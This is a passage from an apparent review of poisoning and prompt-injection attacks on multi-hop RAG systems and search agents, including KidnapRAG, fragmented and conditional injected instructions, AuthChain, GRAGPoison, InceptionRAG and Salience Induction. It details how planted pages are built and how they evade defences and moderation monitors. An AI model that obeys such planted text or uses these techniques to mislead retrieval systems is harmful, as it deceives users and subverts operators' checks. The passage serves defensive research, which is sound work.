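No more than half of the passages can be above the median, so when a search returns five passages, this version can remove at most two. That may be enough if the other three are genuine. But a search for KidnapRAG's invented subject is likely to return five planted passages, and at least three would get through. Kim and colleagues assume that every search returns at least one genuine passage, which is reasonable for the user's question but not for a subject the attacker made up.

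The defences worked very unevenly. In this table for HotpotQA, the first number in each cell is KidnapRAG's success rate and the second is exact match:

| Agent and model | No defence | Sandwich | Spotlighting | RAGDefender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | 39% / 20% | 28% / 27% | 28% / 24% | 47% / 26% |
| ReAct, Llama-3.3-70B | 64% / 20% | 66% / 16% | 22% / 11% | 40% / 41% |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | 51% / 35% | 18% / 57% | 17% / 57% | 10% / 67% |
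| WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 23% / 46% | 14% / 43% | 20% / 46% | 4% / 54% |

With QwQ-32B, all three defences helped, and RAGDefender brought exact match back to within four points of its score without an attack. With Llama-3.3-70B, the Sandwich defence did not help on any test set. This may be because the bait presents the detour as necessary for answering the question, so a reminder of the question does not contradict it.

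Spotlighting cut the attack's success rate with Llama-3.3-70B by about two thirds, but exact match also fell, from 20% to 11%. The agent gave the attacker's text less often but did not return to the right answer. RAGDefender had a similar effect on 2WikiMultihopQA, where the success rate with the same model fell from 62% to 1% but exact match reached only 19%, compared with 54% without an attack. On MuSiQue, RAGDefender barely helped this model, and the attack still succeeded 74% of the time. The limit on how many passages RAGDefender can remove may explain some of its failures, but not its strong results with QwQ-32B.

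Choi and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool, which looks for harmful content, on the agents' reasoning up to the point where the text with the attacker's content arrived. For ReAct on HotpotQA, it flagged none of the KidnapRAG runs, compared with 77% to 100% of runs under other attacks.

The remaining option is to act when the agent chooses its next search. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, defended research agents this way against an attack that spreads one misleading argument over several documents. Their defence puts the user's question back into the prompt whenever the agent writes follow-up questions. On ten test queries, the weighted share of the report's claims that matched the planted documents fell from 38.5% to 18.3%. Ten queries are too few for a reliable estimate, but the approach fits KidnapRAG well because the bait takes effect exactly when the agent chooses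 its next search.

A stricter rule that rejects any search sharing no words with the question would not work for multi-hop questions. "Which river runs through Ostrey?" is the right search for a question about the Tarnfell Museum, even though the two have no name in common. A better test might be whether the new name answers the previous sub-question, which would allow Ostrey and reject an invented subject.

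Keeping the agent close to the question also fails when the planted idea seems relevant. Luo and colleagues tested an attack in which planted pages contain no instructions but introduce a made-up criterion for comparing products or other options. The agent then researched that criterion, and 16% to 28% of its reports ranked the attacker's choice first. Neither a detector for injected instructions nor a defence like the one in *FORGE* stopped the attack.

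### Instructions split into fragments

Screening passages one at a time works best if each harmful instruction is complete within one passage. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) divided an instruction into two incomplete fragments and added a cue that prompted the agent to combine them. The agents were handling email, GitHub repositories or Slack messages, and an attack counted as successful if the agent took an unauthorised action, such as deleting something or sending out protected data. The results are therefore about tool use, not wrong answers to questions.

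On average over seven models, the fragmented instructions succeeded in 61.4% of cases, compared with 32.8% for complete instructions. In both conditions, an automated search repeatedly revised the planted text based on the agent's actions, using up to 129 trial runs per attack. Fragments not adapted to the target succeeded in only 5.1% of cases. Most of the danger thus comes from attackers who can run the target agent repeatedly and watch its actions, which is more access than KidnapRAG requires.

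The results also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Gemma-4-31B carried out 91.4% of the fragmented attacks and GPT-5.6-Luna 8.6%. For GPT-4.1, splitting the instruction made almost no difference (58.0% against 56.8%).

In the test most relevant to multi-hop systems, the fragments arrived in separate tool results. With extra text to help the agent connect them, average success was between 40.7% and 47.6%, depending on how much other material surrounded them. GPT-5.6-Luna never carried out the instruction in this test. In a question-answering system, one fragment could arrive with a page about the museum and the other with a page about the river. The model would see both fragments at the second hop only if the hops shared a context or a sub-answer carried the first fragment forward.

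A defender can stop most of these attacks without finding every piece. When Lee and colleagues removed one fragment from attacks that had worked on four of the models, between 0% and 29% still worked, depending on the model and the setting. None worked when both fragments were removed and only the cue was left.

### Instructions that wait for a condition

An injected instruction can also be complete but apply only when something happens later. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) compared 896 plain commands with conditional versions of them. The agent read the planted text while doing a harmless task, and the user then sent a second message that met the condition. The conditional commands succeeded in 16.5% of cases on average, compared with 2.4% for the plain ones. A command succeeded if the agent made the harmful tool call, so this study, too, measured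 tool use rather than question answering.

The averages cover seven models, four of them older open-weight ones. Grok-4.20 carried out none of the plain commands but 34.2% of the conditional ones. The rate rose from zero to 13.1% for GPT-4.1, but only from zero to 2.1% for two Qwen2.5 models. In smaller trials on nine commercial agents in August 2026, with 30 attempts each, conditional commands succeeded in 43% to 83% of cases and plain ones in at most 3%. Several of these agents ran on their makers' smaller, cheaper models.

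A search agent that answers a single question receives no second message that could trigger an injected instruction. The closest equivalent would be a condition met during the search, such as the agent starting to write its final answer. In the study, the conditions that worked best were polite phrases that users say at the end of a conversation, with success rates of up to 60%. Conditions tied to a task, such as summarising email, seem closer to what could happen during a search, and they succeeded at most 21% of the time. The risk to question answering may therefore be lower than the highest success rates suggest, but this needs to be tested separately.

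The delay also weakens defences that focus on newly arrived text. Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore injected commands, resisted the plain commands but carried out 11.8% of the conditional ones, always after the second message. By then, the planted text had moved into the conversation history, outside the part of the prompt where the model was trained to ignore commands.

Szczepaniak and colleagues conclude that the best time to catch such an instruction is before it enters the prompt. They trained a small detector on conditional commands and used it to screen each text as it arrived. With a threshold set to flag about 5% of harmless texts, the detector reduced attack success on Llama-3.3-70B from 34.3% to 3.0%. However, it relies on surface wording, and they did not harden it against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and could rephrase the condition.

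## False or misleading evidence at a single hop

PoisonedRAG (Zou et al., February 2024) was the first attack to plant false passages in a RAG system's corpus. With five planted passages per question, a system running on GPT-4 gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions (Google search queries), 93% from HotpotQA and 92% from MS-MARCO (based on web searches).

The set-up favoured the attacker. The system read only the five passages that best matched the question, and on HotpotQA the retriever returned all five planted ones almost every time, so the model received almost no genuine evidence. These results show that a model will accept a false claim when all its passages agree on it, but they are weaker evidence about how it chooses between a planted page and a genuine one.

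### Why a planted page can miss the sub-question

The basic version of PoisonedRAG relies on the exact wording of the target question to get its passages retrieved. When Zou and colleagues left that wording out, the share of planted passages that the retriever returned fell from 96% to 48% on Natural Questions and from 89% to 36% on MS-MARCO. With PaLM 2, the attack success rate fell from 97% to 69% and from 91% to 57%, respectively. Omitting the wording made almost no difference on HotpotQA, probably because those questions name people and things that the false passages had to mention anyway.

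A system that splits the question may never search for the whole of it. In the Tarnfell case, a passage of this kind would state that Joss Pell designed the bridge over the river in the museum's town. The first search is only for the museum's location. The retriever might return the passage, since few pages mention the museum, but the passage doesn't name a town. The second search, "Which river runs through Ostrey?", has little in common with the passage. The third is about a bridge over the Leve, a river the passage never names. The attack can therefore fail at each hop, either because the retriever doesn't return the passage or because the passage doesn't answer the sub-question.

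This is an inference from how retrieval works, and it doesn't hold for every multi-step system. IRCoT and DeFT-RAG, for example, begin with a search on the original question. An attacker who can see or guess the sub-questions can also write a passage for each one, as Choi and colleagues did when they compared other attacks with KidnapRAG.

An attacker misleading a multi-hop system has to consider the links between facts as well as the final answer. Researchers have tried putting the whole chain of facts on one page, replacing a link that many questions share, and splitting a false link across two pages.

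### The whole chain on one page

A single planted page has to compete with several genuine passages and with what the model learned in training. In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) designed the AuthChain attack to make the model answer from the planted page instead. That page covers every person, place and thing in the question and the relations between them. Genuine pages often cover only one part each, so the planted page looks the most complete. It also attributes the false answer to a respected institution and gives a recent date, which makes the model's own knowledge seem outdated.

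The researchers tested AuthChain on 100 questions from each of the three sets that Zou and colleagues used. The system read five passages, at most one planted, and the attack succeeded if the attacker's answer appeared in the response. On HotpotQA, AuthChain succeeded in 85% to 90% of cases for six models, including GPT-4o, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. PoisonedRAG, also limited to one page, succeeded in 49% to 69%.

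The page's evidence chain and authority claims both made the attack more effective. With GPT-4o on HotpotQA, the attack succeeded 71% of the time with the evidence chain alone, 78% with the authority claims alone, and 88% with both.

Chang and colleagues also measured how well the authority claims overcome correct evidence. They took 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without any documents, changed the correct answer in genuine documents to a wrong one, and mixed these altered documents with unaltered ones. When three quarters of the documents were correct, GPT-4o gave the wrong answer for 2.5% of the questions. With authority claims added to the altered documents, it did so for 46%. A majority of correct documents therefore gives little protection against a false page that looks official, even when the correct documents agree with the model's own knowledge.

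The chain structure alone is not a sign of an attack. When the researchers rewrote genuine documents with the same structure and surrounded them with false ones, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 80% to 88%. A filter that removed unusually complete pages would also remove some of the most useful evidence.

Two existing defences reduced the damage. InstructRAG has the model explain how the documents support its answer, and AstuteRAG compares the documents with information the model learned in training. With GPT-4o on HotpotQA, AuthChain's success rate fell from 88% to 40% under either defence. But the share of responses containing the correct answer was only 58% with InstructRAG and 52% with AstuteRAG, compared with about 80% without an attack.

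All these tests used a single search for the whole question. The attack held up well when the user phrased the question differently, but a paraphrase still contains all the parts of the question, unlike a sub-question. AuthChain's success against a system that splits questions probably depends on how much of the chain the page spells out. If the page repeated the question's description of the river without naming the town, the attack would have the same problem as PoisonedRAG. If the page said that the museum stands in Kelby, that the Sarn runs through Kelby and that Pell designed the bridge over the Sarn, it could match all three searches and answer all three sub-questions. Even a system that used a fresh prompt for every step might then retrieve the page each time.

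### One false link behind many questions

Some systems organise the corpus before anyone asks a question. GraphRAG uses a language model to extract entities and relations from the documents, such as "the Tarnfell Museum stands in Ostrey". It stores them as a knowledge graph, with entities as points and relations as lines between them. For each question, it retrieves the best-matching entities, along with their relations, summaries of the surrounding parts of the graph and some of the original text.

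*GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GraphRAG's design weakens PoisonedRAG. On MuSiQue, PoisonedRAG caused wrong answers to 88% of questions in an ordinary RAG system but 58% in GraphRAG running on GPT-4o-mini. The paper suggests two reasons. The model that builds the graph may drop a false claim when it processes it alongside a genuine one. GraphRAG also gives priority to entities with many connections, and an entity that appears only in a planted passage has few.

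Their own attack, GRAGPoison, targets relations in the graph that several questions depend on. In one example, the graph records that the malware Stuxnet uses a technique called DLL injection. Questions about detecting Stuxnet and about stopping it both depend on that relation. If the attacker gets the graph to record a different technique, the system looks up how to detect and stop the wrong one. Similarly, a single false relation between the museum and Kelby would mislead both the user who asks about the bridge and the one who asks about the nearest railway station.

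The attacker can't see the graph, so GRAGPoison uses a language model to work out which relations the target questions are likely to share. The planted text presents the false relation as a recent change, so the genuine text seems out of date instead of contradictory. It also connects the false entity to several others, because GraphRAG favours well-connected entities. Without these extra connections, the success rate was 40 to 60 points lower.

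GRAGPoison caused wrong answers to 89% of MuSiQue questions, 76% of questions about geography, 76% about medicine and 96% about computer security. Each false relation affected 2.3 to 3.4 questions on average. Most of the questions had two hops. The result was about the same for 130 MuSiQue questions with three hops, at 88%.

These figures count any wrong answer as a success, including one the system might have given without an attack. Liang and colleagues therefore also report how often the attack produced the particular wrong answer the attacker wanted, which was on 74% to 95% of questions. The comparison with PoisonedRAG is less certain because its reported rates are identical under both definitions on all four sets, which could only be right if every wrong answer was the one the attacker wanted.

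Rewording the question reduced GRAGPoison's success rate by at most 3 points, and letting the model use its own knowledge reduced it by at most 6. Neither defense removes the false relation from the graph. When GPT-4o had written the planted text, checking whether it read like a language model's output worked no better than chance.

Labelling sources by trustworthiness helped much more. The researchers added a score of 3 out of 5 to planted text and 5 out of 5 to genuine text, and the attack's success rate on MuSiQue fell from 89% to 46%. But they knew which texts were planted, and an operator would have to judge the sources without knowing that. Even with perfect labels, the attack worked on nearly half the questions, although 3 out of 5 is a mild warning and a stronger one might have helped more.

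### A false link spread over two pages

The attacks described so far put the whole false claim on a single page, so checking one page at a time can, in principle, catch them. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the claim across two pages. One gives the attacker's answer for a stand-in, an entity that resembles the real one. The other links the stand-in to the real entity without giving the answer.

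In the Tarnfell case, one page might place an invented Harrow Gallery in Kelby, and the other might state that the gallery and the museum are in the same town. Neither page places the museum in Kelby, but a model that believes both will conclude that it is there. A checker would have to look up both places to find that the second page's claim is false, and no genuine page would mention the gallery.

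Zhang and colleagues ran one search for the whole question and gave the model ten passages, two of them planted. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the attacker's answer to 88% of questions from Natural Questions, 90% from HotpotQA and 83% from MS-MARCO. Besides the two halves of the claim, the planted passages each ended with a short addition that either vouched for the passage or pressed the model to treat the two entities as the same. Some of these additions read like instructions, so the full attack is part false evidence and part injected instruction.

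The success rates for Gemini 2.0 Flash with different versions of the pages show how much the additions contributed:

| Planted pages | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split claim only | 42% | 66% | 40% |
| With randomly chosen additions | 50% | 73% | 41% |
| With one optimised pair for all questions | 50% | 65% | 22% |
| With additions adapted to each question | 88% | 90% | 83% |

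Most of the improvement came from adapting the additions to each question. The attacker submitted the question and the two pages to the target system, looked at the answer and tried again with different additions, up to 25 times. In the highest rates, a question counts as a success if any of those attempts worked. An attacker who couldn't test the pages first would do no better than the rates in the second or third row. An operator might also notice someone repeatedly sending the same question with slightly different documents attached.

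Zhang and colleagues conclude that better reasoning makes a model more vulnerable, because the model has to connect the pages itself, but their evidence for a general link is weak. The full attack did succeed much less often with the small Llama-2-7B, at 46% on Natural Questions. But when they used only the split claim, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the attacker's answer 45% of the time, and Grok 4 Fast, a much newer reasoning model, gave it 49% of the time. On MS-MARCO, Grok's rate was lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

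Five filters varied widely in how much they reduced the attack's success rate on HotpotQA. The rate was still 75% with a filter that flags passages with unusual influence on the model's attention, and 79% with one that removes passages contradicting the rest. It fell to 51% when a language model judged each passage, to 24% with RAGDefender, which flags passages that resemble one another, and to 15% with FilterRAG, which flags an unusual concentration of the question's words. The last two probably worked because both planted pages repeated words from the question to be retrieved. None of the five was designed to detect injected instructions, though doing so might have exposed the additions.

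The attack would work on a system that splits the question only if the system brought the two pages together. A search agent might do so on its own. After reading that the museum and the Harrow Gallery are in the same town, it could reasonably search for the gallery, which only the attacker's page would mention. Answering from each page separately would break the connection. This reduced the attack's success, but it also markedly lowered accuracy on HotpotQA, where the model needs to combine facts from different pages.

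### True statements that favour the wrong entity

In Salience Induction, an attack that Zhou and colleagues published in July 2026, the attacker edits a page that the system already retrieves to change which of its facts stand out. The edit adds no false claims or commands. A checker that could compare every claim with the truth would therefore miss this attack, though it would catch all of the attacks above.

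In one example, the question asks what reverses the effect of the active ingredient in Pradaxa, a blood thinner. The right answer is idarucizumab. The page containing this answer also mentions warfarin, another blood thinner, which vitamin K counteracts. The attacker moves the sentence about warfarin to the top, puts it in bold, adds a true sentence that connects the two drugs, and moves idarucizumab further down. The model then uses the facts about warfarin and answers "vitamin K", which does not work against Pradaxa.

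The edits can also make statements about the right entity sound less certain and statements about the wrong one sound more certain. Zhou and colleagues call the wrong entity a decoy. In a multi-hop question, the decoy can become the bridge entity for the next search.

They describe the model's choice with a score. For each candidate entity $e$ on the page,

$$B(e) = \alpha R(e) + \beta S(e).$$

$R(e)$ is relevance, or how well the entity fits the sub-question. $S(e)$ is salience, or how prominent the entity is on the page, which depends on its position, the formatting, the tone and the words around it. Both lie between 0 and 1, and the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ reflect how much each affects a particular model's choice. The model picks the entity with the highest score.

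Let $\Delta R$ be the relevance of the correct entity minus that of the decoy, and $\Delta S$ the salience of the decoy minus that of the correct entity. The decoy wins when

$$\alpha\,\Delta R < \beta\,\Delta S.$$

Suppose the museum's page also mentions its storage depot in Kelby. With invented numbers, Ostrey has a relevance of 0.9 and Kelby 0.6, and the weights are $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$. If Ostrey's salience is 0.7 and Kelby's is 0.3, their scores are 1.25 and 0.75, and the model correctly picks Ostrey. If an attacker then edits the page so that Ostrey's salience drops to 0.2 and Kelby's rises to 0.9, the scores become 1.0 and 1.05, and the model picks Kelby, although no fact about either town has changed.

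The formula is useful because it makes predictions that Zhou and colleagues could test, though they don't claim that a language model actually computes such a sum. One prediction is that presentation alone can change the model's choice. When they only moved sentences and made them sound more or less certain, the model chose a wrong entity for 19 of 50 questions. Another is that an attack gets harder as the decoy becomes less relevant, which agrees with the results of the main experiment.

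### How often the edits worked

The researchers built a new test set, SalientWiki-MH, so that they could observe each intermediate choice in the main experiment. It has 524 three-hop questions about finance and medicine, each with full Wikipedia pages and a list of possible decoys. They kept a question only if at least two of three models could answer it by the intended route. They used 144 of the questions for the main experiment.

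A language model proposed the edits one at a time, with up to six rounds per question. An automatic check rejected edits that introduced a false claim or a command, or that exceeded the limit of 30% of the text. On average, the edits used only 8.4%. After each accepted edit, the attacker ran the target agent again to see what it would do.

The agent, GPT-5.1 in a ReAct loop, had answered all 144 questions correctly before the attack. After reading an edited page, it made a wrong choice on 120 of them (83%). It chose the attacker's intended decoy on 75 questions (52%), and its final answer changed on 91 (63%). At least 29 wrong choices therefore did not change the final answer, either because the agent recovered or because the wrong entity happened to lead to the same answer.

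The more closely a decoy resembled the right entity, the more often the attack worked. Attacks caused a wrong choice 96% of the time when the decoy had the same kind of role on the page as the right entity, 85% when its role was related, and 69% when its role was distant.

The highest rate may include some answers that were not wrong. One published example asks which country has the stock exchange where the insurer AXA is listed. The original page names both the New York Stock Exchange and Euronext Paris, but the test set accepts only the United States. After the attack, the agent chose Paris and answered "France", which also fits the page. The edits also replaced the plain statement about the listing with a vaguer one, so the claim that they preserve every fact is doubtful in this case.

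Two reviewers checked 100 of the questions and judged 97% of the reference answers correct and 95% of the questions clear. They did not check whether a decoy could also lead to a correct answer, so the 69% for decoys with a distant role is a safer estimate for questions with only one right answer.

The researchers also tested the same edited pages on four other models without adapting the edits. In the same ReAct loop, the rate of wrong choices was 48% for Gemini 3 Flash, 55% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 63% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 65% for Qwen3-Max. An attacker could therefore prepare the edits on one model and use them against another, though with less success. All five models date from 2025, and several are smaller versions, so the rates for the strongest models of late 2026 are unknown.

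The rate also fell when only the agent's design changed and the model was still GPT-5.1. It was 62% with Reflexion, which has the model review its own steps, and 59% with an agent that makes structured tool calls. Some of the 83% therefore came from fitting the edits to one agent.

Three conditions limit how far the results apply:

- The attacker needs to run the target agent, or a similar one, while searching for edits. The attacker sees only its searches and answers, not its private reasoning, but many private systems would not allow even that.
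- The page has to contain a suitable decoy. Every question in the test had at least two, so 83% is not a rate for multi-hop questions in general. A vague relation such as "predecessor company" is easier to attack than a precise one such as a country code.
- The main test assumed that the system would retrieve the edited page. With a real retriever returning three pages per search, the rate was 75%. That retriever searched only the pages belonging to the test questions, and a larger corpus would offer more competition.

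### Removing the emphasis before the model reads

Most existing defences did almost nothing, as these results for GPT-5.1 show:

| Defence | Wrong choices under attack | Correct answers without attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 100% |
| Instruction detector | 82.6% | 100% |
| Tags around retrieved text | 81.2% | 100% |
| Groundedness check | 83.0% | 100% |
| Vote over three runs | 75.7% | 98.6% |
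| Paraphrasing each page | 50.7% | 88.9% |
| Summarising each page | 39.6% | 77.8% |
| Salience Normalization | 15.3% | 94.4% |
| Salience Normalization, adaptive attacker | 23.6% | 94.4% |

The edited pages contained no commands for the instruction detector to find. The groundedness check used GPT-5.1 to look for unreliable documents, but the pages contained no false claims. Voting failed because each run read the same page and usually made the same mistake. Paraphrasing and summarising did better because they incidentally undid some of the emphasis, but they also lost information the model needed.

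Salience Normalization, which Zhou and colleagues designed for this attack, removes the emphasis. It splits each page into sentences, shuffles them and strips out headings, bold type and lists. It then deletes words that express certainty or doubt and weakens phrases that give an entity a special role, for example by deleting "primary" from "primary manufacturer". This takes less than 50 milliseconds per page and does not use a language model.

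The last change mattered most. Without it, the rate of wrong choices was 36% instead of 15%. Similarly, when the researchers removed parts of the attack, removing the added linking sentence reduced its success the most, by 25 points. A fact's position on the page seems to matter less than whether the surrounding words make it look like an answer.

In the standard test, the attacker prepared the pages for an agent without this defence. The adaptive attacker knew the whole procedure, including the word lists, and applied it to each edited page before trying the page on the agent. The edits that still worked used phrases that were not on the lists. The rate rose to 23.6%, still far below 83.3%. However, this was only one adaptive attack, and the same six-round limit may have weakened it.

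When there was no attack, the defence reduced accuracy by 5.6 points, or 8 of the 144 questions. Some of that loss is probably unavoidable. If a question asks for a drug's primary manufacturer, deleting "primary" removes the word that distinguishes the right company from the others. Shuffling could also separate a sentence that begins with "it" or "the following year" from the sentence needed to understand it. The word lists cover only finance and medicine, and Zhou and colleagues estimate that an expert would need two to four hours to extend them to each new field.

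## How often later steps correct a wrong sub-answer

A system that splits a question has more chances to notice a false claim, but it also runs more searches that can return one. Researchers disagree about whether agentic RAG is safer than a single search, and there is evidence for both views. Choi and colleagues consider it harder to poison, because an agent that keeps reasoning about the user's question can ignore planted pages that are only loosely relevant. Mishra and colleagues consider it riskier, because every new search could return an injected instruction.

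### Lower success in conversations

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared 13 attacks under the same conditions. In one test, they turned each question from Natural Questions into a five-turn conversation. A language model wrote the first four turns, including the assistant's replies, and then a last question that relied on them, like "And who designed it?" The system under test reworded this question to make sense on its own, used it to search, and then answered.

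With GPT-4o-mini, 12 of the 13 attacks succeeded less often than against a single search for the original question. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 44%, and the rate for a simple injected instruction fell from 94% to 17%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the rewording, which made the planted passages harder to retrieve. Their figures support this for PoisonedRAG, whose retrieval score (on a scale of 0 to 1) fell from 0.96 to 0.65, about the same proportion as its success rate. The false claims therefore seem to have been as convincing as before whenever they were retrieved. The injected instruction's success rate fell much more than the drop in its retrieval score (0.91 to 0.52) would explain, perhaps because the instruction told the model how to answer the original question, which had been reworded.

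This test doesn't show a later step correcting an earlier one, because the attacks didn't alter the first four turns. The model that wrote those turns had the correct answer, so they may even have contained hints about it.

Phantom, which is meant to make the system answer "I don't know", was the only attack that succeeded more often in conversations. Its success rate rose from zero to 20% with GPT-4o-mini and was 73% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the retriever never returned Phantom's text in either case, so something else in the set-up must have caused these refusals, which casts doubt on the measurements.

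### Six ways of organising the search

Zhang and colleagues also tried passages written for a single-search system on six other designs. The sequential design, AAR, still searches once but uses a different retriever. The branching design, SuRe, drafts several candidate answers, summarises the evidence for each and picks the best. The conditional design, Adaptive-RAG, first decides whether the question needs a search. The other three, IRCoT, FLARE and RQ-RAG, are loops. FLARE searches only when the model's answer has a low probability, and RQ-RAG breaks the question into sub-questions.

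| Design | PoisonedRAG succeeds | Injected instruction succeeds | Correct under PoisonedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 62% | 94% | 27% |
| AAR (sequential) | 66% | 100% | 23% |
| SuRe (branching) | 48% | 67% | 34% |
| Adaptive-RAG (conditional) | 55% | 94% | 27% |
| IRCoT (loop) | 60% | 94% | 27% |
| FLARE (loop) | 11% | 4% | 65% |
| RQ-RAG (loop) | 70% | 71% | 26% |

Only FLARE resisted both attacks well. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to FLARE skipping the search when the model is already confident, and they recommend adaptive retrieval as a defence. But Adaptive-RAG can also skip the search, and it did little better than the single-search system. FLARE also gains less from correct passages because it seldom reads documents. When the researchers added 30 correct passages per question to the corpus, the single-search system answered 89% of questions correctly under PoisonedRAG,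 while FLARE answered only 77%.

RQ-RAG is the only one of the six that explicitly splits questions. PoisonedRAG and two attacks built like it succeeded slightly more often against it than against a single search, while injected instructions succeeded less often. The success rate of one attack that tries to make the system refuse to answer fell from 85% to 2%.

All these questions came from Natural Questions, where one search is usually enough. IRCoT, for instance, stops as soon as it has an answer, so it would often have stopped after one poisoned search, which would explain why its results are nearly identical to those of the single-search system. The experiment shows that a loop gives no protection if it ends after the first poisoned search, but it provides little evidence about whether a second or third search would have exposed the error.

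### An agent that was easier to mislead

The strongest evidence that later steps fail to correct errors comes from fact-checking. In *ADMIT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked a ReAct agent running on GPT-4o that received a claim, wrote its own search queries and returned a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough information. They planted five passages for each of 100 claims per test set. The agent returned the opposite of the correct verdict for 88% to 94% of claims, depending on the test set.

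The same model with a single search gave the wrong verdict on 81% of general-knowledge claims, 81% of climate claims, 78% of health claims and 95% of science claims. The agent did worse on every topic except science. It wrote its own queries, but its searches still returned at least 98% of the planted passages.

Several differences between this test and the conversation test probably explain the opposite results:

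- **Matching the searches.** The attacker in *ADMIT* split each claim into likely search queries and wrote passages to match them. In the conversation test, the passages matched the original question, which the system then reworded.
- **Competition from genuine pages.** Each of the agent's searches returned five passages, so five planted ones could take every place. When the single-search system read ten passages, at least half of them genuine, the attack's success rate was between 59% and 82%.
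- **The goal.** The attacker needed one of only three possible verdicts. An attacker who wants the answer "Joss Pell" has to get a particular name through every hop.
- **Preparation.** The attacker revised each passage against a test fact-checker that had usually read genuine evidence from the web. When the agent found such evidence, the planted passage often already had a reply to it.

The attacks that Choi and colleagues compared with KidnapRAG also had pages that matched the searches, but they still usually failed on HotpotQA, so matching can't be the whole explanation. The text on those pages was unrelated to the question, whereas the passages in *ADMIT* contained arguments about the claim itself.

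*Architecture Matters* (2026) found a similar split within a single agentic system. Attacks using documents that simply contradicted the truth succeeded 14.9% of the time, but the system was much more vulnerable to CorruptRAG-AK, an attack that presents the false answer persuasively. About 88% of that attack's advantage came from what the documents said, and the rest came from better retrieval. The paper suggests that comparing sources helps the model resist a crude contradiction but exposes it more to a well-argued one.

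Wu and colleagues also tried 50 claims that each combined several facts, without the agent and with one planted passage per claim. The attack succeeded on 42% of them, compared with 23% to 44% of ordinary claims when a single passage was used against the same model. Combining several facts therefore gave no obvious protection, although the attacker knew in advance how each claim would be split.

### Changing a step on purpose

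In all these tests, a low success rate can mean that the planted text never reached the model or that the model recovered after reading it. Another group of experiments isolates recovery by skipping the search and changing a step in the model's reasoning directly. Most of these studies were designed for a different purpose, to test whether a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, determines the answer.

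Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, put a mistake into one sentence of a model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. The effect depended heavily on the task. On a scale where 0 means that mistakes never changed the answer, the score was 0.07 for easy school science questions, of which the model got 96% right without written reasoning, and 0.52 for algebra problems, of which it got only 28% right without it. A model that can answer without the steps can ignore an error in them. They also found that larger models relied less on their written steps on most tasks.

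In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on systems that split the question into sub-questions. They used a model from the Claude 1.3 family on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, a quarter of them yes-or-no questions from HotpotQA. In a separate test, the user suggested a wrong answer in the prompt.

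| Form of reasoning | Correct answers | Answers changed by one corrupted step | Accuracy lost to a suggested wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Sub-questions, shared context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Sub-questions, separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Answering each sub-question in a separate context gave the best protection against the user's suggestion, because the model never saw the suggestion while answering. But it also made the final answer depend most on the sub-answers, so a corrupted one did the most damage. Radhakrishnan and colleagues counted this dependence as a success, since a person who reads the sub-answers can see where the final answer came from. It also makes a defender's job harder, because the sub-answer "Kelby" is more likely to lead to the final answer "Joss Pell".

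Even with separate contexts, about two thirds of the answers survived a corrupted step, but the model didn't necessarily correct the error in each case, because some errors don't affect the answer. One question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. They formed in 1996 and 2004, so the answer would still be yes if an error changed 1996 to 1999. Yes-or-no questions allow many harmless errors like this, usually more than questions that ask for a name.

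### Newer experiments

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) used only questions that the model had first answered correctly. They altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. The model could then ignore the error and still reach the right answer, explicitly correct the error, or follow it to a wrong answer. They say this test imitates several situations, including one where retrieved documents appear in the middle of a model's reasoning.

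Gemma-2-9B followed the error in 3.9% of cases on school maths problems, 22.3% on MMLU (exam questions) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The maths problems were also altered differently from the other two sets, but the type of alteration had little effect. Numerical errors led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases on the arithmetic task in BIG-Bench Hard. Within MMLU, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for "global facts".

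The pattern was similar for Llama-3.1-8B. A small DeepSeek-R1 model trained for reasoning followed errors less often.

Jia and Mu are less certain about how the model recovers. The language model that sorted the results labelled between 4% and 89% of the recoveries as cases of ignoring the error, depending on the instructions they gave it. Those instructions did not affect whether the final answer was wrong. A defender should therefore give more weight to the final answer than to how often the answering model writes that it noticed a mistake.

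Some larger models recover well from a wrong first step. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), such a step reduced the accuracy of most open reasoning models by 3.7% to 11.4% but had no effect on Qwen3-235B-A22B.

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, shows how easily such experiments can mislead. Corrupting the last third of worked solutions to maths problems, which normally end with a line stating the answer, reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B by 76 points. With the answer line removed, the drop was only 4 points. Most of the original effect came from changing the stated answer rather than breaking the reasoning.

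When the reasoning was left correct and only the stated answer was changed, models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, Phi-4 with 14 billion in 30%, and Qwen2.5-32B in about 1%. The larger models could apparently rely on the correct reasoning. That may not help a system with separate contexts, because its record contains only sub-questions and their stated answers, without the reasoning.

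These experiments also suggest that models resist errors best on questions they could have answered without retrieval. Operators add retrieval mostly for questions the model can't answer alone, such as those about a company's own documents, recent events or an obscure museum. A low rate of followed errors on well-known facts therefore probably underestimates the rate on these questions.

### Measuring one hop at a time

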